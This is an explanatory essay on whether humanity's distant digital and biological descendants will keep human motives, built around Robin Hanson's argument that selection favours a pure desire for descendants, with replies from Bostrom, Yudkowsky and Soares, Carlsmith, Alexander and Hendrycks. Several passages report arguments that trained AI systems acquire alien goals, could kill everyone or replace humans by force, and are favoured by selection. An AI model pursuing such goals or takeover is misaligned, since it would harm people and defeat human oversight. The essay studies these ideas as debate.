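# Will humanity's distant digital descendants still want what humans want?

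## Who the descendants are and what is predicted about them

Economists, philosophers and evolutionary theorists who try to forecast the very long run have asked what humanity's descendants will want about a million years from now, and whether a person today would recognise any of their motives. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has written about this question since the 2000s, and much of the debate responds to him. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written about what could go wrong. The answer matters to anyone who hopes the far future will go well, because the galaxy could fill with creatures that only multiply, rather than ones that love, play and feel.

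"Descendant" here means any being that comes causally from present humans, whether by birth, copying or design, and whatever it is made of. The word does not imply approval, so the minds people build are their descendants even if people come to dislike them.

### Kinds of descendant

Some descendants may be biological in the ordinary way, with genes and an upbringing from their parents. Others may have rewritten genomes. The essay *Biointelligence Explosion* predicts a comprehensive redesign of human nature, with kinds of consciousness that natural selection could not reach because the intermediate forms would have been less fit.

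Minds that engineers design from scratch start with the motives their makers or their training gave them. Hanson expects many of those motives to be human. *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by Frank Lantz, paraphrases a series of Hanson's conversations on the subject. In one of them, Hanson says that artificial minds sell best when they act as though they share their customers' values.

An upload is a mind run on a computer by copying the structure of a particular human brain. Hanson calls this an "em", short for emulation. He described the procedure to David Wright in the podcast episode *Robin Hanson on Distant Futures and Aliens*. Technicians would scan a brain in fine spatial and chemical detail to learn which kinds of cell it contains and which cells connect to which. They would also need a computer model of each kind of cell that covers what signals it takes in, how its state changes, and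 what signals it sends out. Connecting the cell models according to the scan would produce a model of the whole brain. If the scan and the cell models were good enough, the brain model would respond to any situation as the original would. With artificial eyes, ears, hands and a mouth, it could have a conversation or do a job.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches its target's outputs but may not reproduce what happens inside it. An emulation produces the same outputs by running the same internal dynamics at some chosen level of detail. Anyone who wants a person's motives to carry over, as well as their outward behavior, has reason to insist on an emulation.

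Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, reported that the largest complete map of a fly's nervous system as of September 2026 covered over 166,000 neurons. Such a map omits the exact strength and delay of each connection. Programmers have built demonstrations on it, but Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, says bluntly that "we have not uploaded flies". A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fruit fly's, and the Allen Institute, in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, estimates that a human emulation is a few decades away. Over a million years, a delay of decades or centuries hardly matters, so the important question is whether uploading is possible at all.

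### How selection works, and on what

Selection is the change in a population's make-up that follows when heritable differences affect reproduction. It requires that members of the population differ from one another (variation), that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble the rest of the population (heritability), and that the differences affect how many offspring each member leaves (differential reproduction). A type's fitness is its long-run rate of multiplying relative to its rivals. When all three conditions hold, types with higher fitness take up a growing share of the population, whether or not anyone intends it.

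Given enough time, a small reproductive advantage can make a rare type common. Suppose one type multiplies 1 percent faster per generation than the rest and begins as one individual in a million. After *t* generations, the ratio of its numbers to everyone else's is about 10⁻⁶ × 1.01ᵗ. That ratio reaches 1, making the type half the population, after about 1,390 generations, or about 35,000 years at 25 years per generation. A million years contains 40,000 such generations. The advantage accumulates only if the type is heritable, meaning that its children are more likely than other children to belong to it.

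The definition doesn't require genes, and copied software can meet its conditions at least as well as living things do. Uploads of different people differ from the start, and copies of the same person diverge as they learn different things or somebody edits them. A copy inherits everything, including a habit picked up last week, whereas a child gets half of each parent's genes and none of their memories. Some uploads would also leave more copies than others, for instance because employers prefer them and pay for the hardware. Hanson told Wright that billions of copies of one person would be feasible, and that only the output of computer factories would limit the rate. A generation could then be far shorter than 25 years.

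Cultures fit the model of natural selection more loosely. Their practices differ, and Lantz paraphrases Hanson as saying that successful cultures spread by persisting, growing and being copied by other cultures. But a society can drop a practice within a lifetime or borrow one from an unrelated society, so inheritance is less faithful and it is harder to say what is reproducing. In *On Evolved Values*, a 2021 blog post, Hanson warns against treating the spread of a single habit as success. His example is a person whose actions make the colour purple more popular. If purple doesn't help reproduce the other traits that led the person to promote it, those traits become rarer relative to their rivals, and purple eventually declines with them. The whole package of traits has to reproduce, and that package may be as large as a community or a work team.

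The conditions for an evolutionary forecast can also fail. In his 2008 book chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson gives his own version of them, which requires enough stability of personalities across generations, enough generations, and enough variation. By "personality" he means a creature's strategies, goals, plans and other behavioural tendencies. He then imagines a strong central government that holds all colonists from Earth to nearly the same personality for a million years. Without variation, colonisation will be slow if the standard colonist wants it to be.

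### Goals, means and drives

Whether a motive survives depends on what kind it is. A final goal is something wanted for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something wanted as a means to something else. A person who wants money only to travel would lose interest in money if travel were free. A proximate drive is a motive, such as hunger, lust or affection, that led to offspring in the past without being a desire for offspring.

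Sex is the standard example. Before reliable contraception, creatures with a strong appetite for sex tended to have children whether or not they thought about children, so the appetite spread. But the appetite is for sex itself, which may be a final goal for the person who has it. With contraception, a couple can satisfy the drive for decades and have no children. A person with a direct desire for descendants consciously holds having more descendants as a final goal. Such a person would use contraception only when it raised the eventual total, perhaps by spacing births so that more children survived, and would see sex as one method among several.

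Bostrom (2009) observes that people's present reproductive instincts and child-rearing preferences do not maximise fitness, and that fertility has fallen sharply in high-income countries. He adds that humans are not in evolutionary equilibrium, because biological evolution takes many generations to reshape behaviour.

People's final goals are harder to identify. Hanson argues, in Lantz's paraphrase, that people do not know whether they want sex in order to have babies, babies in order to have sex, or either one in order to win their friends' good opinion. Introspection is therefore weak evidence. Behavior is more useful evidence when people can pursue one goal without the other, as contraception lets them have sex without having babies. The same ambiguity affects forecasts. "Our descendants will still love their friends" may mean that affection remains a final goal, or that they keep friends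 because friends help them to multiply. As long as friends do help them multiply, the two are hard to tell apart from outside.

### Why a million years

Hanson thinks the year one million may be easier to forecast than the end of this century. In his 2008 chapter, he notes that the early human population doubled about every quarter of a million years, and then about every thousand years once farming began. Since the Industrial Revolution, the economy has doubled roughly every fifteen years, and earlier transitions suggest to him that another might cut the doubling time to two weeks. Important innovations are hard to anticipate, so it is hard to predict what people will be able to do even a few doublings ahead. Hanson therefore looks past the period of rapid change to a time when innovation has long since run into limits that people can already identify, such as the speed of light. He assumes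 that by then technology no longer improves much and is almost equally available to everyone.

Some slowdown of this sort is hard to avoid. An economy that kept doubling every fifteen years would grow by a factor of 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, in about 4,000 years. The further assumption that competition will still exist when growth levels off is much less secure.

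Hanson gave Wright another reason why the near future can be harder to predict than the distant future. Predicting what rich creatures will do requires knowing what they want, while for poor creatures it is enough to know what they must do to survive. He expects people fifty years from now still to be rich, whereas the descendants in his 2008 chapter have no more than they need to survive.

A million years is a round figure, and the reasoning doesn't depend on it. The forecast assumes that innovation levels off and that selection then acts over many generations under fairly stable conditions. If that happened within ten thousand years, the forecast would apply sooner, and if conditions never settled, it would be unreliable at any date. In *To Beat Aliens We Must Become Aliens*, Hanson supposes that humanity must probably go through several more ages, each with big changes in surroundings,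 habits, styles of thinking and priorities, before it can spread widely through space.

### The predictions

Hanson predicts that, with enough further evolution, descendants of every kind will know that they simply value having more descendants. *On Evolved Values* applies this prediction to both biological and artificial minds. These descendants might still want other things, but as a means to having more descendants.

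Bostrom describes a different possible loss, without claiming it will happen. Competition might eliminate human-type minds and leave a busy, advanced civilisation without what he calls eudaemonic agents, beings that remain conscious and keep pursuits worth having for their own sake.

In a July 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values have an inherent disadvantage against "locusts", agents that want only to expand and consume resources as fast as possible. Others expect good values to survive competition with little loss. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that wholly unrestrained locusts would reduce the future's expected value by about 20 percent, except in worlds where attackers in space have too little to fear from defenders.

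Values might also last because somebody fixes them early. This is called value lock-in, a state in which a civilisation's governing values can no longer change, or change only very slowly. One route to it is a singleton, a world order with a single highest decision-making power that can prevent challenges to itself. Hanson thinks only a halt to evolution could prevent the outcome he predicts. He takes that possibility seriously but dislikes it, because he expects a civilisation that clings to its old values to rot.

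Another view is that useful social motives will recur. Hanson holds a version of this too. In Lantz's paraphrase, he expects values that have a function to continue, and artificial minds to want others to like them for reasons similar to ours. This is compatible with his main prediction, because creatures whose only final goal is to have descendants could still have such motives as a means to that goal. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, suggested to him in the same conversation that beneath our instrumental values is a core, such as experiencing happiness, that has changed little. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* is more doubtful about agreement on ends. Health, wealth and autonomy serve many different goals, so people can agree on their value and still want different things in the end.

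A final view is that nobody can know, which Hanson partly concedes. He told Wright that the space of possible minds is enormous, and that it is hard to tell which features of human life would suit any future creature and which are peculiar to humans. He claimed that the assumptions in his 2008 chapter, taken together, had at least a 5 percent chance of applying well to at least 5 percent of descendants.

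## What would count as alien, and what as extinct

We have to decide what counts as a good fit before we can score a forecast that applies "well" to 5 percent of descendants. The word "alien" also needs a definition. If a creature helps its friends but feels nothing while doing so, one reader will find it alien and another will find it familiar, and both could claim to have been right whatever happened.

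### Four dimensions of resemblance

A creature's motivation can resemble a human's in four respects: its final goals, the drives that produce its behaviour, what wanting feels like to it (if it feels like anything), and how it behaves. Each can change while the others stay the same.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superhuman AI would kill everyone, use squirrels as an example in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A squirrel hoards nuts because it has an urge to, and it may not know that winter is coming. A squirrel that wanted only to pass on its genes would also bury nuts in autumn, as part of a plan to survive until the mating season, but it would have a different final goal and no need for the urge.

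The difference would show in the details of behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a few studies in which squirrels failed to recover more than 70 percent of the nuts they hid, whereas a planner would presumably pick places it could remember. They also describe studies of beavers, which plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that experimenters have made silent. An animal that wanted a sound dam would plug the silent leaks too. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* makes a similar point about people, arguing that nobody whose deliberate goal was to spread their genes would eat a cookie unless they were starving. Unusual conditions, such as silent leaks or contraception, reveal goals and drives that ordinary behaviour hides.

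Feeling is the hardest dimension to check. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that chess programs win without the dedication and will to win that human players rely on. They expect that a powerful artificial mind could likewise learn about the world without feeling curious. In *Losing the Future*, they guess that consciousness is unnecessary for efficient thinking, but admit that they don't understand the question well enough to be confident. There is no agreed test for consciousness in an unfamiliar mind, so even a visitor to the year one million might not be able to tell whether that guess was right.

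### The human range as a yardstick

We can judge how alien a descendant is by comparing its motives with those of known humans, past and present. On a given dimension, a descendant is recognisable if some known people have been like that, and alien if nobody has. A prediction can then be proved wrong, provided the forecaster also says how finely to describe a motive. A very specific description would make a teenager's wish to win a particular video game alien to her great-grandmother, while a very broad one would treat humans and bacteria as alike because both seek resources. Affection, curiosity, grief and the wish for status are at about the right level, because people from unrelated cultures can recognise them in one another.

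Whether our descendants count as alien also depends on whether we compare them with individual humans or with whole populations. Most people do not try to have as many offspring as they can, but Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, thinks it is safe to assume that some people alive today would, as uploads, make many copies of themselves and happily give up leisure to increase their fitness. A strong desire for descendants is therefore within the human range, but a population in which everyone had it would be unlike any recorded society.

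Hanson's forecast goes further, to creatures that want nothing for its own sake except as many offspring as possible. Even a person with that goal presumably enjoys food and company too, so even one of Hanson's creatures would have alien final goals.

### Hard cases

A celibate monk has no children and may have given up property, but his motives fall within the human range on every dimension. A test that equated human motives with the motives that spread genes would exclude him, even though monasteries have lasted for centuries in several cultures. A descendant would therefore not be alien merely because it had no interest in offspring.

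Foragers of 50,000 years ago also belong in the range, as past humans, and including them keeps it from being limited to present habits. They left no record of what they wanted, so researchers have to infer it from remains and from recent foragers. Hanson describes foragers as egalitarian, leisurely and promiscuous, and the farmers who followed them as living with hard work, war, slavery and marriage. If he is right, values have already changed a great deal without leaving the human range.

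A chimpanzee has allies, rivals and a bond with its young, so many of its drives overlap with ours. It cannot hold goals that depend on language, such as winning an argument about justice. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that chimpanzees do not extend concern to everyone, but that many early human societies did not either. Resemblance to humans is a matter of degree. Descendants that resembled us as much as chimpanzees do would have familiar drives but not human-type minds.

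A business corporation pursues goals, grows and drives rivals out of the market. Bostrom notes that people generally assume corporations and states have no consciousness beyond that of the people in them, and close them down "without compunction" when they stop serving anyone. All the drives and feelings belong to the employees, and the corporation as a whole has no motives of a human kind. A future civilisation could similarly be made up of parts with familiar motives and still be unfamiliar as a whole.

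Suppose an upload gladly ends itself so that its copies can use its computer. Parents and soldiers have died for others, so the goal is recognisable, but it is harder to find a human example of someone doing so as calmly as one leaves a meeting. If the upload thinks of the copies as itself, it doesn't believe it is giving up much, and that belief is unfamiliar rather than the goal. No known human has had copies, so comparing the upload with known humans doesn't clearly settle whether its behaviour is alien.

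Finally, a being might show affection only when it calculates that doing so is useful. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who form alliances by working out exact degrees of kinship or by explicit agreement, and who never develop a fellow feeling that could extend to anyone. Such a being might visit a sick ally as often as a human friend would, but stop when the ally was no longer useful. Some people treat useful acquaintances this way, so one such relationship is not alien. A being incapable of any other kind would have alien drives, even if its behaviour looked familiar.

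### Senses of extinction

"Extinct" can mean at least four things:

- The lineage ends, and no descendants of any kind remain.
- The species ends by turning into another. The early relatives of mammals are gone in this sense, although mice and people descend from them.
- Human-type minds vanish while other descendants live on.
- Human-type minds persist but hold a shrinking share of the population and its wealth.

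Extinction and alien minds can each occur without the other. Biological humans could die out while uploads kept human-type minds going. People could also rewrite their genomes until creatures with human bodies had minds unlike any human's, without anyone dying early.

Bostrom worries that human-type minds may be the best design only under the constraints of biological neurons. He argues that there may be no niche for them once engineers can copy parts of minds and link brains at high bandwidth. If none of their replacements were conscious, he would call even a rich society "uninhabited". In a milder version, the workers are conscious but spend their lives on drab, repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure", and humour, games and friendship might disappear.

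Bostrom also distinguishes two senses in which one type of agent can outcompete another. The winners may gradually take the losers' resources until the losers die out, as usually happens in nature. Or the losers may survive indefinitely, perhaps in the same numbers as before, while their share of the population and its wealth keeps falling.

Human-type minds can grow in number even as their share of all minds falls. Suppose they and their rivals start out equally numerous, but human-type minds double every thousand years and their rivals every five hundred. After ten thousand years there would be about a thousand times as many human-type minds as at the start, but they would make up only about one mind in a thousand.

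Bostrom counts this as a disaster too, because the rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. He also doubts that a dwindling minority could protect its property forever. But he describes one case in which a falling share would not be a loss. Robots that owned property and felt nothing could increase total resources so much that eudaemonic agents ended up with more than they would otherwise have had. Hugh Desmond objects to measuring future human success by population size and ecological dominance, the measures by which some biologists rank ants among evolution's greatest successes.

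Lineages can also survive by giving up what made them worth preserving. Bostrom suggests that some agents might lose their eudaemonic inclinations, or permanently suppress them, to stay competitive. An agent that suppressed them would keep its final goals, but an observer would never see it act on those goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an odder borderline case, in which an artificial mind kills everyone but keeps records of their brains. It later sells a copy of the records to distant aliens, who run the people as software in a zoo. Yudkowsky and Soares joke that the people in the zoo could debate whether everyone had really died. On the definitions above, the human lineage would have stopped and then restarted.

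### The dispute over strange wants

Yudkowsky and Soares expect artificial minds to have alien final goals because of how such minds are trained. Engineers train current AI systems by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to a program and strengthens whatever improves its performance. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this process, much like natural selection, keeps the mechanism that most easily produces useful behaviour. Humans evolved to enjoy sweetness because it was a simple proxy for nutrition, and a taste for nutrition itself would have required ancestors who understood it. The proxy worked until people became clever enough to make sweet foods that harm them. A trained mind would likewise acquire proxies for whatever its training rewarded, and would pursue them in unexpected ways once it had more options.

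They regard love and friendship as products of the same kind of process, but no less precious for that. They guess that empathy arose because human ancestors predicted one another by using their own brains as models. Imagining someone else's experience was never fully separate from their own feelings, so people wince when they see somebody drop a rock on a toe. An artificial mind that didn't start with a humanlike brain could not use this shortcut. They call the story oversimplified, and it is hard to test because it concerns the ancient history of a single lineage.

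Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, objects that this reasoning "proves way too much". He argues that natural selection or training will also change our other descendants, so if nobody can predict what a changed mind wants, nobody can predict what those descendants will want either. If we divide future creatures into a small "us" and a much larger "them", the same reasoning implies that they will kill us. People would then have to prevent any future with many changed creatures, artificial or not.

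Hanson doubts that joy is rare among possible minds, that past selection or training tells us nothing about later wants, and that people can influence new minds only at the start. People might instead reward some behaviour and discourage the rest over a long period. Vasco Grilo, who reposted the essay, supported this last point with a passage by Maarten Boudry about dogs. Most breeds became friendly because breeders controlled which dogs reproduced. The comparison works only while someone keeps that kind of control, which is a lot to assume over a million years.

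Hanson made a similar objection in a 2012 reply to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. He quoted their warning about machines, replaced "machines" with "descendants", and argued that the result was the old fear that powerful children will reject their parents' values.

Digital minds can vary far more widely than biological ones. Humans grow from similar genomes into similar brains, which limits what culture can change. One commenter on the 2012 reply said that generations disagree about comparatively small matters, such as which god to believe in or whether to kill their enemies. Wanting to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computing hardware would be a much larger difference. Another commenter distinguished uploads, which begin with a person's values, from designed systems, whose makers have to work out how to instil values at all.

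Hanson replies that culture makes humans quite pliable too. History supports his critics here, because cultures have differed enormously while all drawing on the same basic drives. But over a million years, people could redesign their genomes and edit their uploads, so biological descent would no longer keep anyone near the present human range. Hanson's comparison between artificial and other descendants is therefore more plausible for the distant future than for the next century.

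A commenter on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* answers Hanson by comparing changes in values to changes in an engine's blueprint. Random changes will ruin the engine, but a competent engineer can change the design and keep it running. On this view, the danger comes from change that nobody steers, and people who value fun can deliberately create others who value it. This answers the charge of condemning all change, but Hanson has a good reply. Carlsmith reports that Hanson thinks human values have changed mainly through competition, accident and new technology, with little help from rational reflection. If so, nobody steered most past changes in human values either.

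Writers disagree about how much one can predict about a mind from the way it was formed. Falk Lieder, commenting on Hanson's essay, argues that people could have predicted a taste for something like ice cream. A mind with limited resources needs simple ways to detect that it has achieved something useful. These detectors check only a few features, so new things with those features will set them off. Erich Grunewald replied that this may explain ice cream but not poetry, chess or monasticism. Lieder could be right that motives will misfire even if his theory doesn't show how. Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, is closer to Lieder. He traces human values to competition for scarce resources and denies that they are arbitrary. If he is right, similar competition might produce some similar values, though probably only at the level of "curiosity"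 or "affection". The wide space of possible minds shows that alien descendants are possible, but it is weak evidence of how likely they are.

### Whether a difference would be bad

Whether our descendants will differ from us is a separate question from whether the difference would be bad. Some humans have enjoyed cruelty, so a motive can be human without deserving to spread across a galaxy. Strange creatures could also be welcome. Yudkowsky and Soares say they hardly care whether beings a billion years from now have "two eyes or five eyes", as long as those beings care about one another and live full lives. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they describe a civilisation locked into twenty-first-century values as dystopian. They also quote the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed us all and humans were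 not the final form of intelligent life.

In his essay on how humanity might come to match expansive aliens, Hanson asks whether foragers should have wanted to prevent farming, or farmers to prevent industry. In Twitter polls he ran on the subject, respondents thought by about two to one that foragers' and farmers' own values would have led them to prevent the age that followed. Majorities thought that pre-human primates would not have prevented humans, and that people of the industrial age would not prevent an age of uploads. The respondents were guessing, and Hanson's followers are not a representative sample. Still, he took the results as bad news, because an age with a world government might succeed in stopping its successors.

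Carlsmith argues that it proves little that people today are glad their ancestors didn't stop values from changing. Almost any creature would be glad that its predecessors left its values alone, including one that wants to maximise suffering. He thinks a better test is whether the ancient Greeks would approve of modern values after full reflection. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson seems to believe that the Greeks would be horrified even after reflection, though Carlsmith suspects he overestimates how horrified they would be. But if Hanson is right, Carlsmith sees no reason for people now to welcome descendants who would horrify them in the same way. He still shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling what future people value.

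In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2024) takes a position between not caring what succeeds humanity and insisting that its successors be human. In one of his two stories, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember humans fondly, and make art and argue about philosophy in ways no human could follow. In the other, an unconscious machine turns everything into paperclips. He could accept the robots' future and expects the default outcome to fall between the two, so whether he would accept that outcome depends on which resemblances to humans survive.

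Consciousness matters most to Alexander, since losing it forever might be a total loss. He would also be more willing to accept successors who were distinct individuals, and he hopes they would have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Science is more secure than music, because even a paperclip maximiser would study physics to make better machines, while music may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work. Alexander doesn't expect people to preserve these traits by merging with machines. He points out that for about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs alone, but that the human now adds nothing.

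Alexander also cares how the successors take over. He imagines a fleet of conscious, individual aliens, with hopes and dreams, coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. He thinks almost anyone would resist them and would be right to, because people have rights to life, liberty and property however advanced their attackers are. He would be most willing to let AI replace humans if it did not want to replace them by force.

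## The argument that selection leaves only the desire for descendants

In *Evolved Preferences* (1997), Hanson remarked that if people like us dominated a rich future civilisation, we would probably approve of its choices about space exploration, science and individual freedom. He then asked whether evolutionary pressure would change what our descendants value, and recommended a 1990 article on the selection of preferences by the economists Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart. By December 2021, when he wrote *On Evolved Values*, he thought evolutionary pressure would change those values, and called the result "one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions I know".

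### The premises

Hanson doesn't number his premises, but the argument in *On Evolved Values* comes to this:

1. Descendants differ in their motives, and pass those motives on to their own descendants.
2. Motives affect how many descendants a creature leaves.
3. These conditions last long enough for the more prolific types to take over.
4. In varied and changing environments, an explicit, abstract goal of having descendants guides action better than a bundle of separate drives.
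5. So descendants will come to value having descendants, knowingly and directly.

The first three premises concern only behaviour. Hanson borrows from expected utility theory, which explains an agent's choices by its beliefs about what will happen and how much it values each outcome. In these terms, he argues, an evolved creature should act roughly as if it had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants relative to its rivals. He claims this only for the environments in which the creature's ancestors evolved. The nut-burying squirrel fits this description without thinking about offspring.

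The fourth premise moves from behaviour to motives. Humans can think abstractly, but Hanson says they have hardly applied this ability to their own values, and still act on "a big mess of opaque habits and desires". Drives that led to descendants in one environment can fail to do so in another, as the desire for sex did once people had contraception. A creature that understood that these drives had served to produce descendants could work out how to have them in each new environment. It is disputed whether evolution would produce such creatures. If it didn't, a million years of selection could still leave a population motivated by love, worry and the wish to impress, with many children as a side effect.

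Hanson also leaves open whether all kinds of distant descendants count equally toward the goal, and how much it matters if one disaster could strike all of them at once. A commenter on *On Evolved Values* accepted the main prediction but objected to the phrase "more descendants". Genetic evolution favours inclusive fitness, which also counts relatives such as nieces and nephews, and the right measure for future minds will depend on how they reproduce.

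Another reader, commenting on Hanson's follow-up post *More On Evolved Values*, asked what the descendants are supposed to reproduce. No parent would be happy with a million children if the children were mindless frogs. An upload that edits its copies to make them more productive would have to decide how much they could change and still count as its descendants. If its standard were too loose, it would spend resources on successors that didn't share its goal, and if it were too strict, it would give up useful improvements. Selection would act on this standard as well as on how strongly creatures wanted descendants, so two successful lineages could both want descendants but mean different things by it.

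### How widely Hanson applies it

Hanson applies the argument to artificial minds too, and to any environment that allows enough selection. If our descendants live among mobs that punish anyone who breaks the mob's norms, selection will favour creatures that please their mobs. If a democratic world government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour those who gain influence over it, and if an autocrat decides, it will favour those who please him. In each case, Hanson expects the creatures to treat pleasing those in power as a means to more descendants.

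He says the same of groups. Whole communities or work teams might reproduce as single units, and he expects selection to make them value the reproduction of both the unit and its parts. Biology gives some reason to doubt that they would value the reproduction of the parts. *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, a 2026 article in a French biology journal, describes major evolutionary transitions as cases in which formerly independent entities become parts of a new unit and share a reproductive fate. An animal's cells are an example. A liver cell's genes reach the next generation only through the body's eggs or sperm, and a liver cell that multiplied regardless of the body's needs would be cancerous.

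A mind inside a larger unit might want the unit to have descendants, as Hanson expects. Or it might do its job out of loyalty or love of the work, and never think about reproduction. Most worker ants leave no offspring, although ant colonies reproduce successfully. If most future minds are workers of this kind, Hanson could be wrong about what most of them want even if he is right about the units.

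Hanson argues that someone who builds a bridge or makes a useful invention at the expense of their own long-run reproduction helps civilisation now but makes people with such altruistic tendencies rarer later. He asks whether civilisation is better off with more of these acts today and fewer in the future. He says people may reasonably decide that they don't care about winning the evolutionary game, but then they have to accept that tendencies like theirs will make up a shrinking share of future behaviour.

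Hanson concedes that evolution could be halted, though he dislikes the idea and thinks it would take a strong, civilisation-wide government. Later the same day, he added that there may be many stable arrangements, or equilibria, that selection could lead to. In some of them, whatever maximised reproduction might also maximise other things that people value. Hanson doubts that anyone could maintain the conditions for such an equilibrium for long, and thinks the equilibrium itself might drift towards other values. But if many equilibria exist, accidents of history could decide which one our descendants reach, and some might be pleasant to live in.

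### The arithmetic of a small advantage

Suppose that one type of creature has a constant reproductive advantage *s* per generation over everyone else. The type's odds are its numbers divided by the numbers of all the others, and they grow as

odds(*t*) = odds(0) × e^(*st*)

where *t* is the number of generations. A type that starts at one in a million reaches half the population, or odds of 1, after ln(1,000,000)/*s* generations, which is about 13.8/*s*. With *s* = 0.01, that is about 1,380 generations, close to the earlier figure.

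| Advantage per generation | Generations to reach half | Time at 25 years a generation | Time at one day a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 138 | 3,500 years | under 5 months |
| 0.01 | 1,380 | 35,000 years | under 4 years |
| 0.001 | 13,800 | 345,000 years | 38 years |
| 0.0001 | 138,000 | 3.5 million years | 380 years |

Over the 40,000 human generations in a million years, any constant advantage above about 0.00035 is enough to take the type from one in a million to half the population. That is roughly one extra surviving child for every 2,900 that rivals have, which is too small a difference to notice in a lifetime. The type's initial rarity matters much less than one might expect. If it began at one in a billion, an advantage of 0.01 would still take it to half the population in about 52,000 years.

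These figures assume that the advantage is the same in every generation. If it varies, its long-run average determines how far the desire for descendants spreads. A desire that raised reproduction by 1 percent in hard centuries and lowered it by 1 percent in easy ones would hardly spread if the two were equally common.

The formula also ignores luck. A single carrier of a new trait with a small advantage *s* has about a 2*s* chance of founding a lasting line, which is 2 percent when *s* is 0.01. Luck matters less if many carriers exist at the start, and a trait found in one in a million of today's eight billion people would have about 8,000 carriers.

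Imperfect inheritance is a more serious problem. Suppose a fraction *m* of the type's offspring drop the motive in each generation and nobody outside the type picks it up. If *m* is smaller than *s*, the type levels off at about 1 − *m*/*s* of the population. With an advantage of 0.01, it would level off at about 80 percent if one child in 500 dropped the motive, and it would never spread if one child in 50 did. Human children abandon their parents' goals quite often, although other people's children sometimes adopt them. An upload's copies would start with the motive intact, so *m* could be much smaller, provided the copies didn't change their minds and nobody edited them.

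Finally, the formula treats the motive as spreading independently of a creature's other traits. Suppose one upload gains a 1 percent advantage from wanting descendants, while another doesn't want them but gains a 5 percent advantage because employers value its work. The second upload's copies would take over. The desire for descendants would then have to arise again among those copies, starting from a small share. A million years would allow many such rounds, but in any one of them, competence could determine whose copies take over.

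### Whether made minds vary and inherit enough

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that artificial minds will easily meet the conditions for natural selection. He expects many different AI agents to exist at once because users have different needs. An army wants an agent for its defence, while a company wants one that raises profits. Varied groups of agents can also divide up work and are less likely to share a fatal weakness.

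Hendrycks says inheritance requires only some similarity between one version and the next. Even when engineers train a system from scratch, they reuse designs, data and training methods that worked before. He also thinks several generations of AI could pass within minutes, so millions or billions of generations might pass in a human lifetime. At that speed, a million years would be far more time than Hanson's argument requires.

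In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) accept that AI systems can meet these minimal conditions, but argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, which places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions, including how faithfully offspring copy their parents and how far an individual's success depends on its own features rather than luck. Rabbits and bacteria evolve in a strongly Darwinian way. Empires are a marginal case because they grow or shrink without clearly reproducing.

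Boudry and Friederich point out that AI developers borrow ideas from competitors as well as from their own earlier products. This tangles the family tree, which weakens selection. Designers also make large changes at once or start from scratch, whereas biological evolution mostly moves in small steps.

This is a difficulty for Hanson, because the descendants he describes might be able to edit their own motives. If a mind could acquire a new motive from a stranger in an afternoon, motives would spread partly because they were attractive or useful to the minds that adopted them. A motive that appealed to many minds could spread faster than one that led its owners to have many descendants. Frequent redesign causes a similar problem. If a company replaces its artificial workers every year with unrelated models, the workers' motives have no lineage, although the company and its owners do.

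Hanson can answer, as he does about the colour purple, that selection will act on whatever package of traits persists. That reply preserves the argument but makes the forecast less definite, because nobody knows whether what persists will be a mind, a company or a tradition.

### Types that do better when they are rare

An advantage can also shrink as the type that has it becomes common. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and it can keep several types in a population indefinitely. For example, if most newborns were male, parents who produced daughters would have more grandchildren on average, so daughters would become more common until the advantage disappeared. This keeps either sex from driving out the other. Thousands of species of plankton likewise live on sunlight in the same oceans, partly because viruses and predators do best by attacking whichever species is most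 abundant.

Suppose instead that a type has a 1 percent advantage when it is very rare, but the advantage falls steadily as the type's share rises and reaches zero at 30 percent. The type will grow quickly at first, but its share will stop rising at 30 percent and will still be 30 percent after 40,000 generations.

Creatures bent on having as many descendants as possible might follow this pattern. A few of them could do very well among trusting neighbours. But if most creatures were like that, they might waste resources fighting one another, and others might ally against whichever was growing fastest. A minority of more peaceful creatures could then keep its share of the population.

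But this only guarantees variety in how creatures behave, and creatures with the same final goal can behave in different ways. A parent who wanted as many grandchildren as possible would have children of whichever sex was scarcer. A creature that wanted descendants could likewise be peaceable whenever that left it with more of them. Other final goals would last only if having them brought some benefit that a calculating creature couldn't get by imitation. Trust might be such a benefit. If creatures could tell which partners cared about them for their own sake, and preferred to deal with those partners, real affection could last, and one of the equilibria in Hanson's second concession would exist.

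### Who controls reproduction

Hanson's argument also assumes that creatures compete to reproduce, but someone else might decide which ones reproduce, as dog breeders have long done. For Boudry and Friederich, domestication means control over reproduction, and an animal goes feral when it escapes that control. House cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. The evolution of dogs meets the minimal definition of natural selection, yet breeders made many breeds meek by killing aggressive dogs or keeping them from mating, and produced fighting dogs when they wanted them.

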